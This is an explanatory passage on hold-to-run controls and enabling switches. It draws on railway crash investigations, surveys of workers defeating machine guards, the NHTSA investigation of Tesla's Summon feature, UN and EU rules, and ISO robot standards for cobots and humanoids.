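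The tramway later added automatic braking for trams that go too fast at high-risk places. This equipment measures the tram's speed and location, so it works the same way whether the driver is asleep, distracted or confused. It depends on knowing in advance where the sharp curves are and how fast a tram can safely take them. A robot's designer can also build in protection against known hazards, for example by limiting speed near a doorway, but cannot do this for unforeseen hazards, when a person's judgment is most useful.

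### People who defeat the control on purpose

The Waterfall investigators also found signs that drivers had been deliberately defeating the pedal. Each cab carried red signal flags on wooden sticks, and some drivers knew that colleagues wedged a flagstick between the desk and the pedal to hold it in its middle position. The cab at the rear of the wrecked train had marks under the desk that fitted a flagstick. The NSW Ministry of Transport then examined a random sample of 29 other Tangara cars and found similar marks in every one.

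In eight of the cars, somebody had also stuck a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Investigators heard of elastic bands and heavy bags being used to hold the twist handle in position. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers had probably made most of them. The marks show that the practice was widespread, but not how often any driver did it. There was no evidence that the driver who died had ever done it.

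The pedal's third position did not prevent this, because a stick of the right length holds a pedal in the middle position as well as a foot does. Someone can defeat a three-position hand switch the same way, with a clamp or rubber band that presses it just hard enough. This is easier because a panic stop takes much more force than holding the switch, and almost any force in between will do.

The pedal was uncomfortable, which gave healthy drivers a reason to disable it. Some reportedly used the flags to avoid leg cramps and to move around the cab. The same design also failed to stop the train when a driver collapsed.

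A 2006 German survey estimated that workers had defeated more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. In another German survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, 839 respondents estimated that tampering had made safeguards ineffective on 27.2% of machines.

These figures do not show how much the problem has shrunk. The first counts safeguards and the second counts machines, which can have several safeguards each. If every machine had two safeguards and workers had defeated a third of all safeguards, between a third and two-thirds of machines would have at least one defeated. Compared with that, 27.2% of machines would be an improvement. But the earlier survey covered only metalworking, where the problem may be worse than elsewhere. Both figures are estimates by safety specialists, who did not inspect a random sample of machines. The estimates may be too low because workers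 hide tampering from specialists, or too high because specialists remember the worst machines best.

According to the later survey, workers mostly defeated safeguards during troubleshooting, setup and repair, and did so more where managers tolerated it. These tasks often require a person to watch the machine move with the guard open. ISO's rule for open guards allows this in a special mode with a held control. If a machine lacks such a mode, or the mode is too slow or awkward for the job, the worker may well bypass the guard instead. An enabling switch can therefore make workers less likely to defeat other safeguards, if they are willing to use it.

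One result from the same survey favours held controls. The group of safeguards that includes two-hand controls was the least defeated. Of the respondents, 14.9% said that workers defeated this group frequently or permanently, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as doors and hatches.

This may be partly because manufacturers design two-hand controls to resist tampering. A door is also more of a nuisance during fault-finding, because it blocks the view and stops the machine each time someone opens it. Movable guards may also be more common, so that more specialists have seen a defeated one. The percentages count respondents rather than devices, and the first covers a group of safeguards. They suggest that two-hand controls resist defeat fairly well, but they do not measure how often people defeat them.

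### Presence, attention and understanding

A held control is evidence only that someone is present, and even that is uncertain if an object such as a flagstick can hold the control in place. A person can be present without paying attention, which means watching and being able to respond. Even a person who is paying attention may not understand what the machine is doing, what it is about to do or whether that is safe.

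| What the designer wants to know | Evidence a device can collect | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone there? | A steady press on a pedal, button or enabling switch | A limp leg or a wedged object presses it |
| Are they paying attention? | A fresh response to a prompt, or the position of the eyes and head | The person responds out of habit, looks without noticing, or has a lapse between prompts |
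| Do they understand what is happening? | Commands that fit the situation | The person copies a routine, or has mistaken where they are |

At Sandilands, investigators thought the driver might have regained awareness before the curve but become confused about where he was and which way he was travelling. If so, he was awake and possibly looking ahead, and a device that checked only for attention might not have detected a problem.

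The guard at Waterfall is a clearer example. He rode at the back of the train with access to an emergency brake, and the railway counted on guards as a second protection if a driver collapsed. He told investigators that he did not realise anything was wrong until the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

The investigators thought the guard was probably very tired, so he may not have been fully alert. But even an alert guard would have had little evidence that anything was wrong. At least 37% of trains that January had exceeded the limit of 75 kilometres per hour on the same stretch, and guards were probably used to travelling there at up to 90. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was low because a runaway train felt much like an ordinary one for most of the run, and nobody had trained guards to tell the difference. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge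 a driver, so their criterion for stopping the train was strict.

A held switch would not have helped the guard. He saw no reason to let go until the train failed to brake where he knew it normally did, so he would have kept holding the switch until then. To let go sooner, he would have needed an earlier sign of trouble, such as a speed display with the limit marked on it.

A technician who commands each movement gives some evidence of understanding, but someone who only permits a robot's own plan gives none, because the switch sends the same signal whether they have checked the plan or are holding it because the robot has always been right before. People who approve an AI agent's requests can also start doing so by habit.

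## What happened when hold-to-run was used on self-driving cars?

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets some of its cars drive themselves across a car park to their owner, who has to hold down a button in a phone app the whole way. The car chooses its own path, and the owner can only let it continue or stop it. Customers have used the feature often enough to provide the closest large field record of people using a held button to supervise a machine that plans its own movements.

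### How the feature works

The app's two main modes are Come to Me, in which the car drives to the user, and Go to Target, in which it drives to a pin the user places on a map. According to InsideEVs' *How Does Tesla's Summon Feature Work?*, the user presses and holds an on-screen button to start the car moving, and the car stops when they let go. Tesla says in its manual that the car navigates around obstacles by itself.

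The same app has a simpler mode called Dumb Summon, with one button for forward and another for reverse. It is close to an industrial hold-to-run control, because the user chooses the direction and knows what the car should do next. In the other two modes, the user chooses only the destination and learns the route by watching the car drive it.

A flat touchscreen button also has no third position to stop the car if a startled user presses harder.

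InsideEVs gives the maximum range as 85 metres. The feature's predecessor, Smart Summon, used the same kind of held button. Tesla's *Smart Summon* page for Japan says the user must be within 6 metres of the car, while its page for Mexico gives a limit of 65 metres.

Tesla tells users to stand where they have a clear line of sight to the car. The app also streams pictures from some of the car's cameras. InsideEVs' *Tesla's New 'Actual Smart Summon' Can Come To You* reported at the launch that the release notes make the owner responsible if anything goes wrong.

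### The American investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 6 January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, lists 16 incidents. Twelve were complaints about the older Smart Summon. In the other four, which involved the new version, the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle.

NHTSA knew of several alleged crashes in which the user had too little time to prevent the impact by releasing the button. It also planned to examine delays in the app's connection, which lengthen the stopping distance. A car at 10 kilometres per hour travels 2.8 metres for every second the stop signal takes to arrive.

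The case closed on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing document, covers about 2,585,000 vehicles and records 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Nobody was injured or killed. Almost all the crashes caused only minor property damage, and none involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The 2,585,000 vehicles are those equipped with Tesla's Full Self-Driving package, whether or not their owners ever used the feature, so an incident rate is better based on the number of sessions. NHTSA puts that number at "millions" and says that a fraction of 1% led to an incident. If there were two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one per 12,600 sessions.

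The true rate may be higher, because NHTSA counted complaints rather than collisions logged by the cars. An owner who scrapes a bollard and pays for the repair may not complain to NHTSA or Tesla. Of the 159 incidents, 17 came from NHTSA's own complaint files, and Tesla supplied the other 142.

### Impacts before the user could react

Almost all the incidents happened when the car or the user failed to detect the surroundings fully or respond to them properly, typically early in a session, for example as the car reversed out of a space close to an obstacle or a kerb. The app did not give the user an all-round view, which made it hard to judge whether the car was about to hit something. The most common collisions were with parking gates, cars parked alongside and short bollards.

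A car that starts from rest 30 centimetres from a bollard and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared reaches it in just under 0.8 seconds. If the user takes 0.53 seconds to let go, the average in Sugimoto's robot experiment, about a quarter of a second remains for the signal to reach the car and the brakes to stop it. The user also may not know which way the car will steer until it moves.

For the first half metre or so, the held button therefore works much like one-time approval. The user can withdraw permission at any moment by letting go, but it may be too late by the time they have a reason to. The button offers more protection later in the trip, when the car has more space around it and the user has seen where it is going.

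Standing in the right place does not fully solve this. A person in front of a car can see the car clearly but cannot see a low bollard behind its rear bumper. The camera pictures could fill that gap only if they showed the area behind the car.

### Blocked cameras that nobody acted on

Two crashes happened in snowy car parks. In both, snow partly or fully covered the car's forward-facing cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the car hit an unoccupied parked vehicle. The app's camera stream showed that the view was blocked, but neither user stopped the car.

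The blocked picture should have been visible well before the impact, so reaction time probably does not explain these crashes. NHTSA does not say why the users failed to act. They may have been watching the car, as Tesla recommends, and missed what was on the phone. Or they may have seen the blocked picture and assumed that the car could manage without that camera.

Supervising the car by line of sight and by phone also divides the user's attention, because the user has to look away from the car to see the screen. A technician can work an enabling switch by feel and keep watching the robot.

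In another crash that NHTSA describes in detail, a car did not yield to a gate arm across the exit lane of a garage, and the user did not stop it. A user might reasonably expect a car to brake for a gate, and by the time it clearly won't, there may be little room left to stop.

### Six updates to the car's perception

Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. Four, all in January 2025, made the car better at detecting a blocked camera. One in February improved the car's response to moving gates, using a neural network that works out which parts of the space around the car are occupied. The last, in November, added object detections from a second network.

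All six improve the car's own perception. As NHTSA describes them, none gives the user a wider view, shortens the delay after the user lets go, or checks that the user is watching.

Tesla had good reasons to start with perception. In these crashes, the car missed the obstacle before the user did, and software can recognise a covered camera without relying on the owner to notice it on a small screen. But as the car's mistakes become rarer, users may be slower to catch the ones that remain. NHTSA does not compare incident numbers before and after the updates, so it is unclear how much the updates helped.

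### How much credit the button deserves

Millions of sessions without a reported injury are encouraging, especially since ordinary car owners held the button rather than trained technicians. This record suggests that a held button can be part of an acceptable way to control a slow machine that steers itself.

The button's contribution is much less clear. The impacts happened at low speed, which limits the damage whether or not anyone lets go of the button. The car also detects many obstacles by itself, and much of what it can hit in a car park is stationary and empty. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) attributes the probe's closure to the finding that all the incidents happened at low speed.

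We cannot use the complaints to separate these causes, because they come from sessions in which the car made a mistake and the user did not correct it in time. A user who saw the car heading for a bollard and let go soon enough had nothing to complain about. The button may have prevented a handful of crashes or many thousands. To estimate the number, Tesla would have to find the sessions in which a user let go and work out whether the car would otherwise have hit something.

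The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence than it appears. If 3% of such crashes injured somebody, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no injuries in 97 of them. None of the crashes involved a pedestrian, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a child walked behind a reversing car.

NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. It said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and it reserved the right to act again. At the opening of the case, NHTSA had said it would evaluate the car's top speed under Actually Smart Summon, the line-of-sight requirements and the effect of connection delays. The closing document gives no results for any of these, although a designer would need the speed and the delay to calculate how close the car can be to an obstacle and still stop in time.

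### The UN rules for remote-controlled parking

Many other countries have specific rules for cars that park themselves while the driver stands outside. Under *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, the driver starts the manoeuvre and the system controls it, much as in Tesla's system.

Under the 2018 text, the driver had to actuate the remote control continuously. The car must stop immediately if:

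- the driver lets go
- the connection between the remote control and the car fails
- the remote control goes beyond the system's maximum range, which may not exceed 6 metres
- somebody opens a door or the boot

A lost connection therefore has the same effect as letting go. This matters because a phone is more likely than a wired pendant to lose contact with the machine. If a car kept driving until it received a stop command, a dropped signal would leave the user unable to stop it from the phone.

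The regulation also limits the speed to 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. If the system controls the accelerator or brakes, the car must be able to detect obstacles and stop for them. The held control is only one of several protections, as in ISO's rule for open guards.

The UN has since amended these rules so that a held button is no longer compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records a vote in November 2021 to accept the driver's continuous movement as an alternative. The purpose was to ensure the driver was attentive. Thirty-four parties to the regulation voted in favour, none voted against and one abstained.

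Movement is harder to fake than a button press, but people can walk without looking where the car is going. A frightened person who freezes with a thumb on a button keeps the car moving, whereas one who freezes while walking should stop it. If the system treated backing away as permission to continue, someone who retreated in alarm would also keep the car moving.

A British expert asked during the discussions how the driver would know how to stop the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a correction the UN adopted in 2026 requires systems based on movement to recognise a simple and obvious action for switching them off.

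The 2018 text did not allow the driver to influence acceleration or braking directly through the remote control, so the driver could only let the manoeuvre continue or stop it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 the UN agreed to another amendment, which lets the driver slow the car or stop it sooner than the system intends. A driver who is unsure about a movement can now slow the car and watch for longer before deciding whether to let it continue.

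### Six metres or fifteen

The maximum range is still 6 metres, but it may soon rise to 15. Experts in the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved an amended industry proposal in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). The final vote is due in March 2027.

The 6-metre limit expressed the need for a line of sight as a distance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers argue that the limit is too short in practice. They say radio signals measure distance poorly inside a garage, so they have to allow a margin that leaves a usable range of only 2 or 3 metres. They also argue that a longer range would reduce blind areas, which is plausible because a person standing 2 metres from a car sees little of its far side. Trailers are another difficulty, because a driver standing behind one can easily be more than 6 metres from the car.

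The evidence that a longer range is safe is weaker. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the manufacturers' claim that systems with longer ranges have been used for several years without negative feedback or identified safety threats. The manufacturers also say that the United States, Canada and China set no maximum range, though China's expert disputed this for China. The claim of no negative feedback is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's 97 crashes, unless the manufacturers do not count Tesla's feature as remote-controlled parking.

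Canada's expert asked for more data and raised the possibility of misuse, and Norway's expert pointed to obstacles. How well a driver can see around the car depends on more than distance. A van can hide a child from a driver 5 metres away, even though a driver 15 metres away in an empty yard may see everything around the car.

A proposal submitted for the UN's June 2026 session would also exempt a car from the parking rules if its driver-assistance system meets a different regulation, UN Regulation No. 171 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

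When the working party approved the longer range, it also supported Japan's request to keep collecting accident data and to look for changes in driver behavior. Such changes could matter as much as the distance itself. In Nagamachi's experiment, people stood so close to a slow robot that they lost the extra time its low speed gave them. Drivers with a longer range may similarly no longer walk to a spot with a clear view.

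## When do standards let a robot run without a held switch?

Industrial standards call for a held switch mainly when a person works close to a live robot in manual mode. In automatic mode, fences, sensors, and limits on speed and force protect people instead, and nobody confirms each motion. A factory robot can therefore stack boxes all day without anyone holding a switch, whereas Tesla has a car's owner hold a button for the whole of a short drive across a car park.

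### Automatic mode

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies to new machines from 20 January 2027. It generally allows a machine to start only when somebody deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. In automatic mode, however, a machine may start, restart after a stoppage or change its operating conditions without human action, as long as this creates no hazard.

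A robot that has been waiting for an empty pallet can therefore start moving again when one arrives, hours after somebody started the program. Letting a single approval last this long is acceptable only because something other than the approval keeps people safe.

A fence can make a robot cell safe. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that safety scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can too. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops the robot when a person breaks one. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger, so it also protects a visitor who doesn't know the robot is there.

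Confirming every motion would also be a poor use of a person. If a robot moves once every four seconds, someone would have to confirm 7,200 movements in an eight-hour shift. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene and to avoid monitoring that takes lengthy concentration. Holding a switch all day while a robot repeats its program would be this kind of monitoring.

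### When the guards are open

A technician who has to free a jammed box or adjust a gripper may need the robot to move with its gate open. The Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for this, which closely match ISO's rule for open guards. The mode selector must simultaneously lock out all other modes, require sustained action, reduce the risk while preventing hazards from linked sequences (in which one movement triggers another), and prevent anyone from triggering a hazardous function through the machine's sensors.

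Suppose a technician opens the gate of a palletising cell because a box has stuck in the gripper. All other modes are off, so a colleague at the main panel can't start the production program. The arm moves slowly, and only while the technician holds the enabling switch. In normal production, the conveyor feeds in another box as soon as the gripper opens, but the ban on hazards from linked sequences prevents this here. If the technician's sleeve passes in front of the box sensor, the arm does not move to collect a box.

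If a machine can't meet all four conditions at once, the Regulation requires its selector to activate other protective measures that ensure a safe area for the work. The law therefore doesn't require a held control in every case, even with the guards open.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the EU's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed rules, which will cover AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people.

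### The 2025 robot standards

The Machinery Regulation covers machines in general, and ISO 10218 sets detailed requirements for industrial robots. The standard has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot with its tool, task and surroundings. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can presume that a robot meets the legal requirements they cover. The listing is under the Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces in January 2027.

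The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, came out on 29 October 2025. ANSI describes the standard's first two parts as harmonised with ISO's, so the requirements for enabling switches should be largely the same. A third part covers the companies that use robots.

Whether a robot needs an enabling switch depends partly on its class. A Class I robot has to meet three limits:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms
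- it exerts no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag
- it moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second

A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II. A 9-kilogram arm that can move at 1 metre per second is therefore in Class II, however little force it can exert. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in this class.

A 10-kilogram mass moving at 250 millimetres per second has about 0.3 joules of energy, as much as a 300-gram object that has fallen 10 centimetres. This is why the standard can be less strict with Class I robots, though a sharp tool on such an arm could still injure someone.

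*Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article from the German workplace-safety commission KAN on the standard's final drafts, says every portable control station for a Class II robot must have an enabling switch. This includes a phone or tablet that can start a motion, but not a tablet that only displays information.

Shida (2026), who works for the switch maker IDEC, writes in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* that the manufacturer of a Class I robot decides through a risk assessment whether it needs an enabling switch. He adds that the switch must be hard-wired rather than part of a touchscreen, which would rule out an on-screen button like Tesla's.

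### How reliable the switch has to be

Engineers grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. An enabling switch fails dangerously when the technician lets go and the robot does not stop. ISO's scale of Performance Levels (PL) runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) are a similar scale from another standard.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 gives a default level for each safety function. IBF Solutions lists these four:

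| Safety function | Requirement | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain | Mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Mandatory under certain conditions | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | Mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can choose a different level, but only after a more detailed risk assessment. Class I robots usually need only PL b.

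The enabling switch has to be more reliable than the emergency stop, probably because a technician inside the fence relies on the switch all the time, whereas the Machinery Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards.

According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at an automation company, one way to satisfy the draft robot standard was to keep the probability of a dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a circuit would fail dangerously about once in 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous use. A thousand robots running continuously would have about four such failures a year.

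A circuit that meets this figure does not need the Category 3 design that the previous edition required. KEBA's specialists wonder whether robots will now get single-channel safety circuits, which lack a second contact to break the circuit if the first welds shut.

These levels describe only the equipment. A PL d circuit will almost always stop the robot when the hand opens, but the level does not measure how often a person notices the danger or lets go in time.

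The new standard relies less on the person in another way. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the previous edition let some robots work in manual mode without safe monitoring of their speed. If the risk assessment allowed it, the enabling switch was the technician's only protection. If a fault made the arm move at 1.5 metres per second, it could travel more than a metre before the technician stopped it.

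KEBA's specialists say that the new edition requires safe monitoring of a Class II robot's speed in reduced-speed manual mode. This change is consistent with the reaction-time experiments, in which low speed provided much of the technician's protection.

The status of fast manual operation is less clear. Earlier editions allowed it with protective devices partly switched off, for watching a process, but KAN reported that the final drafts no longer did. The committee may have changed the text after those drafts, so a designer who wants this mode should check the published wording.

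### Arms that limit their own force

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are the best test of whether people need a held switch, because many of them work next to people without a fence. The new standards avoid the name, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* refers instead to a "collaborative application", because an arm's safety depends on its task and surroundings. For example, an arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife.

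Many of these applications use power and force limiting, which means the robot may touch a person but must not press or hit hard enough to injure them. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, from contact that pushes a part that is free to move away, such as an upper arm.

The designer works out where both kinds of contact could happen and measures the force and pressure there. Force matters most for broad, padded surfaces, and pressure for edges and points. A force of 100 newtons over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a tool tip of half a square centimetre produces 200 newtons per square centimetre. If a value is too high, the designer can slow the arm, pad it, change the tool or remove the place where a hand could get trapped.

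B-Command's *Enabling switch in the HRC*, a pendant supplier's guide to human-robot collaboration, traces the limits to ISO/TS 15066, which in 2016 replaced a general limit of 150 newtons with pain thresholds for 29 zones of the body. ISO has since moved the document's content into ISO 10218.

Force limits work whether or not anyone reacts. They would have helped the people in Fukaya's trials who failed to notice a robot starting out of sight, whereas an enabling switch would not have. They would also protect a bystander who was not holding a switch.

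### Why some cobots had no switch

ISO made three-position switches compulsory on robot pendants in 2006, but the 2016 document on collaborative robots allowed an exception. Under the clause, which B-Command quotes, a manufacturer could leave out the enabling device if a risk assessment found that inherently safe design or safety-rated limits reduced the risk as much as the device normally would.

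The clause didn't specify how to make that comparison. B-Command suggests that a cobot can do without the switch only if the answer to three questions is yes:

- Does the risk assessment rely on power and force limiting alone, without help from scanners or other devices that stop the robot?
- Do the force and pressure limits rule out harm in every conceivable situation, including foreseeable misuse?
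- Are the safety functions equally active in manual and automatic mode?

The last question matters because some robots have protection that works only in automatic mode. An arm that stops when a scanner detects a person can't be taught at close range while the scanner is active. The technician has to override the scanner and then needs an enabling switch, as they would with a fenced robot.

A robot can also require an enabling switch in one area and not in another. In B-Command's example, a light grid divides the robot's space into a shared area, where the robot limits its force and people need no enabling switch, and a normal area, where it runs at full power. If a person enters the normal area, the robot stops, and the person can then move it only with an enabling switch. The designer has to measure collision forces only in the shared area, which may be a small part of the arm's reach.

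Universal Robots, which makes cobots, sells a standard pendant and one with built-in enabling switches. Its *Teach Pendant with 3-Position Enabling Device* describes an earlier version of the second pendant, certified to the 2011 standard, so customers could buy a built-in switch before the new standard arrived. The company says the built-in switch is simpler to install than an add-on switch.

According to Universal Robots' *3PE TP*, the current version has two switches and complies with the 2025 standard for manual mode. It is for workplaces that require a built-in enabling device. Most cobots exceed at least one of the Class I limits, so the new rule for Class II pendants is likely to increase demand. Universal Robots says that when the technician lets go in manual mode, the robot makes a Category 2 stop, a controlled stop that leaves the motors powered.

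### Guiding the arm by hand

A person can also teach many cobots by physically moving the arm. On the earlier Universal Robots pendant, the enabling switch controls all motion in manual mode, including this hand-guiding, which the company calls Freedrive. The technician therefore keeps one hand on the switch and guides the arm with the other.

The switch still has a purpose when the technician is directing the arm by hand, because the motors usually help to support and move the arm, and a wrong setting for the weight of its tool could make it drift or push back. The technician would feel this at once, much as Fukaya's participants reacted faster with a hand resting on the robot.

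Unlike someone supervising a robot that plans its own actions, a person hand-guiding an arm knows exactly which way it should go because they are pushing it. If the arm goes another way, they can tell without comparing its movement with a plan on a screen.

### Does a force-limited arm need a switch?

The argument against a compulsory switch is that it adds little if the force limits already work. It also takes up a hand, and if it makes teaching slow or tiring, workers have a reason to tape it down. Because the switch is there, a manufacturer might put less effort into force limits, as the old rule on unmonitored speed allowed.

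The argument for the switch is strongest during setup, because force limits depend on the tool, the speed and the objects around the arm, all of which a technician changes while programming. Somebody might fit a pointed tool before anyone has measured the new pressures. A switch also guards against an accidental touch on the pendant's screen, because the arm will not move unless the technician is holding the switch.

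B-Command adds that a switch can make the risk assessment much simpler, since the designer doesn't need to prove that every contact is harmless. This saves the designer work, but the switch then takes the place of measurements, so safety depends more on the person. B-Command and IDEC both sell equipment with these switches. Neither B-Command nor Shida gives injury figures for force-limited arms with and without a switch, which would be the most useful evidence.

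Under the 2025 standards, whether a robot needs a held switch depends on the task. A technician who moves a Class II arm from a pendant needs the switch, even if the arm limits its force. When the same arm runs its finished program beside a worker, its force limits can protect the worker, and nobody has to hold a switch. This distinction is sensible because the designer should have checked the limits before production starts, but may not have checked them yet during setup.

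### Machines that travel

The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction for mobile machines. If a person controls a self-propelled machine while walking with it, the machine may move only while they keep operating the control, and its speed must suit a person on foot. Autonomous machines have a supervisor with a different role.

| Type of machine | What the person does | What else the Regulation requires |
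|---|---|---|
| Controlled by a person on foot | Acts on the control continuously | A speed that suits walking, and design against crushing the driver |
| Remote-controlled | Drives from a distance | An automatic stop if the driver loses control, a fault occurs or a validation signal fails to arrive in time |
| Autonomous | Supervises from a distance, but not all the time | An enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both |

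The supervisor of an autonomous machine can remotely stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The system must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and when the protective devices are working. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need their intervention.

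The machine must not be able to operate unless this supervisory function is active. This differs from sustained permission because the function is a piece of equipment, and the Regulation defines it as non-permanent surveillance. The machine can keep working while the supervisor looks at something else. Its own control system must perform the safety functions even when the supervisor is giving the machine orders.

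If a robot that carries a crate across a workshop for thirty seconds counts as autonomous mobile machinery, its maker can't rely on the supervisor to notice a visitor stepping into its path. The robot has to detect the visitor itself, unless a fence or similar safeguard keeps people out. Having a supervisor approve the trip may add some protection, but it doesn't satisfy this legal requirement.

### Limits before consent

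The Machinery Regulation sets an order for reducing risk. The manufacturer first removes or minimises hazards through design, then adds protective measures against those that remain, and finally warns and trains users about any residual risk. Making the arm light and weak is part of the first step. A held switch is a protective measure, but it also depends on training, because the holder has to know when to let go.

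A strong arm that uses a safety system to limit its force is at the second step, as is a held switch, so this order alone doesn't rank force limits above a switch. The other rules show more clearly that engineers prefer to make a machine harmless through its limits, where they can, rather than rely on a person's continuous consent. In automatic mode, a robot may rely on limits and sensors without a held switch. With the guards open, the Regulation's standard package allows a held switch only if the risk is also reduced.

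Standards can reasonably accept a force limit in place of a held switch because the limit still works when the operator is tired or looking away, and it protects everyone within the robot's reach. But someone has to know the hazard in advance and be able to express it as a limit. A robot can spill boiling water on a person, or throw away something valuable, while staying well within its limits on force and speed.

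If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, the Regulation therefore also requires its control system to keep it within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, though this requirement does not make it wait for approval. A narrow task, such as moving boxes between two conveyors, is easy to define. "Tidy the kitchen" is much harder, because whether a movement is right can depend on whether a carton is empty or full.

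The robot standards are also written for controlled workplaces. ISO 10218 covers sites where the operators are working adults and the public is kept out. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The maker of a household robot can use the same method of measuring and limiting force, but would need to check whether limits for working adults are low enough for a child or a frail older person.

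## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

Enabling switches, hold-to-run buttons and two-hand controls depend on the machine being able to reach a safe state as soon as permission ends. An arm bolted to the floor can usually do this by standing still. The person can therefore let go at any moment without checking what the robot is doing, and a needless release wastes only a little time. But a robot that is walking, or carrying a pan of boiling water, may do more harm by stopping at once than by moving for another second.

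### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- **Category 0:** The control system cuts power to the motors immediately. On a robot arm, brakes then clamp the joints.
- **Category 1:** The motors keep their power while they bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the control system cuts it afterwards.
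- **Category 2:** The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, but releasing an enabling switch on Universal Robots' arms causes a category 2 stop. On an Omron mobile robot, according to a manual on ManualsHive, releasing the switch or squeezing it too hard causes a category 1 stop.

A category 0 stop needs the least equipment. A relay and a set of brakes can carry it out even if the robot's software has crashed. The other two categories need working motors and a working controller, at least until the machine has slowed down. This matters less on a fixed arm, because if the controlled stop fails, the safety system can still cut the power and let the brakes stop the arm.

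### Loads, people and places

Even a fixed arm can cause harm by stopping. Suppose it carries an open pan of hot oil at 0.25 metres per second. If it brakes evenly and stops in 0.05 seconds, it travels less than a centimetre but may throw oil over the rim. If it takes half a second, it brakes a tenth as hard but travels about 6 centimetres. The gentler stop is better unless the pan would hit somebody, such as a person whose hand is 3 centimetres in front of it.

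Stopping can also prolong an injury. A robot arm that stops while pressing a person's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped until someone moves the arm.

Stopping safely is harder still when the robot is holding a person. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) expect future humanoids to do tasks such as helping an elderly person out of bed, which goes beyond the current rules for collaborative robots. If a carer let go of an enabling switch halfway through the lift, a category 2 stop would leave the person suspended partway out of bed. Lowering them back onto the bed would probably be safer, but the robot would have to make that new movement after losing permission to move.

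A stationary wheeled robot can be dangerous because of where it is. It may block a fire exit, or stop in a traffic lane just past a blind corner as a forklift approaches. A safe state for these robots therefore has to specify location as well as speed.

### Robots that fall without power

Stopping a walking robot may not make it safe, because it can fall over. Braking every joint and cutting the power is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but Prather and Keller write that designers must generally assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable. The humanoids in their survey average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms.

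If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the limit for reduced speed in manual mode. The fall would take about 1.2 seconds from a 5-degree lean. Someone who reacted in 0.53 seconds, the average release time in Sugimoto's experiment, would have about 0.7 seconds left to get clear. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple and land nearer its feet, but it could still trap a child or a pet underneath.

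A walking robot also has to keep moving in order to stop, much as a person who halts abruptly puts a foot out in front. Engineers call the spot where that foot must land the capture point. In a simple model of walking on level ground, it lies this far ahead of the robot's centre of mass:

*distance = walking speed × √(height of the centre of mass / g)*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a robot walking at 0.8 metres per second has to place its foot about 24 centimetres ahead. At 1.5 metres per second the distance is about 45 centimetres. If the robot can't reach that spot in one step, it needs at least one more.

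Standards commonly require that a stop not introduce new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may have to recoil or shift parts of its body to stay upright, and these movements could create a hazard.

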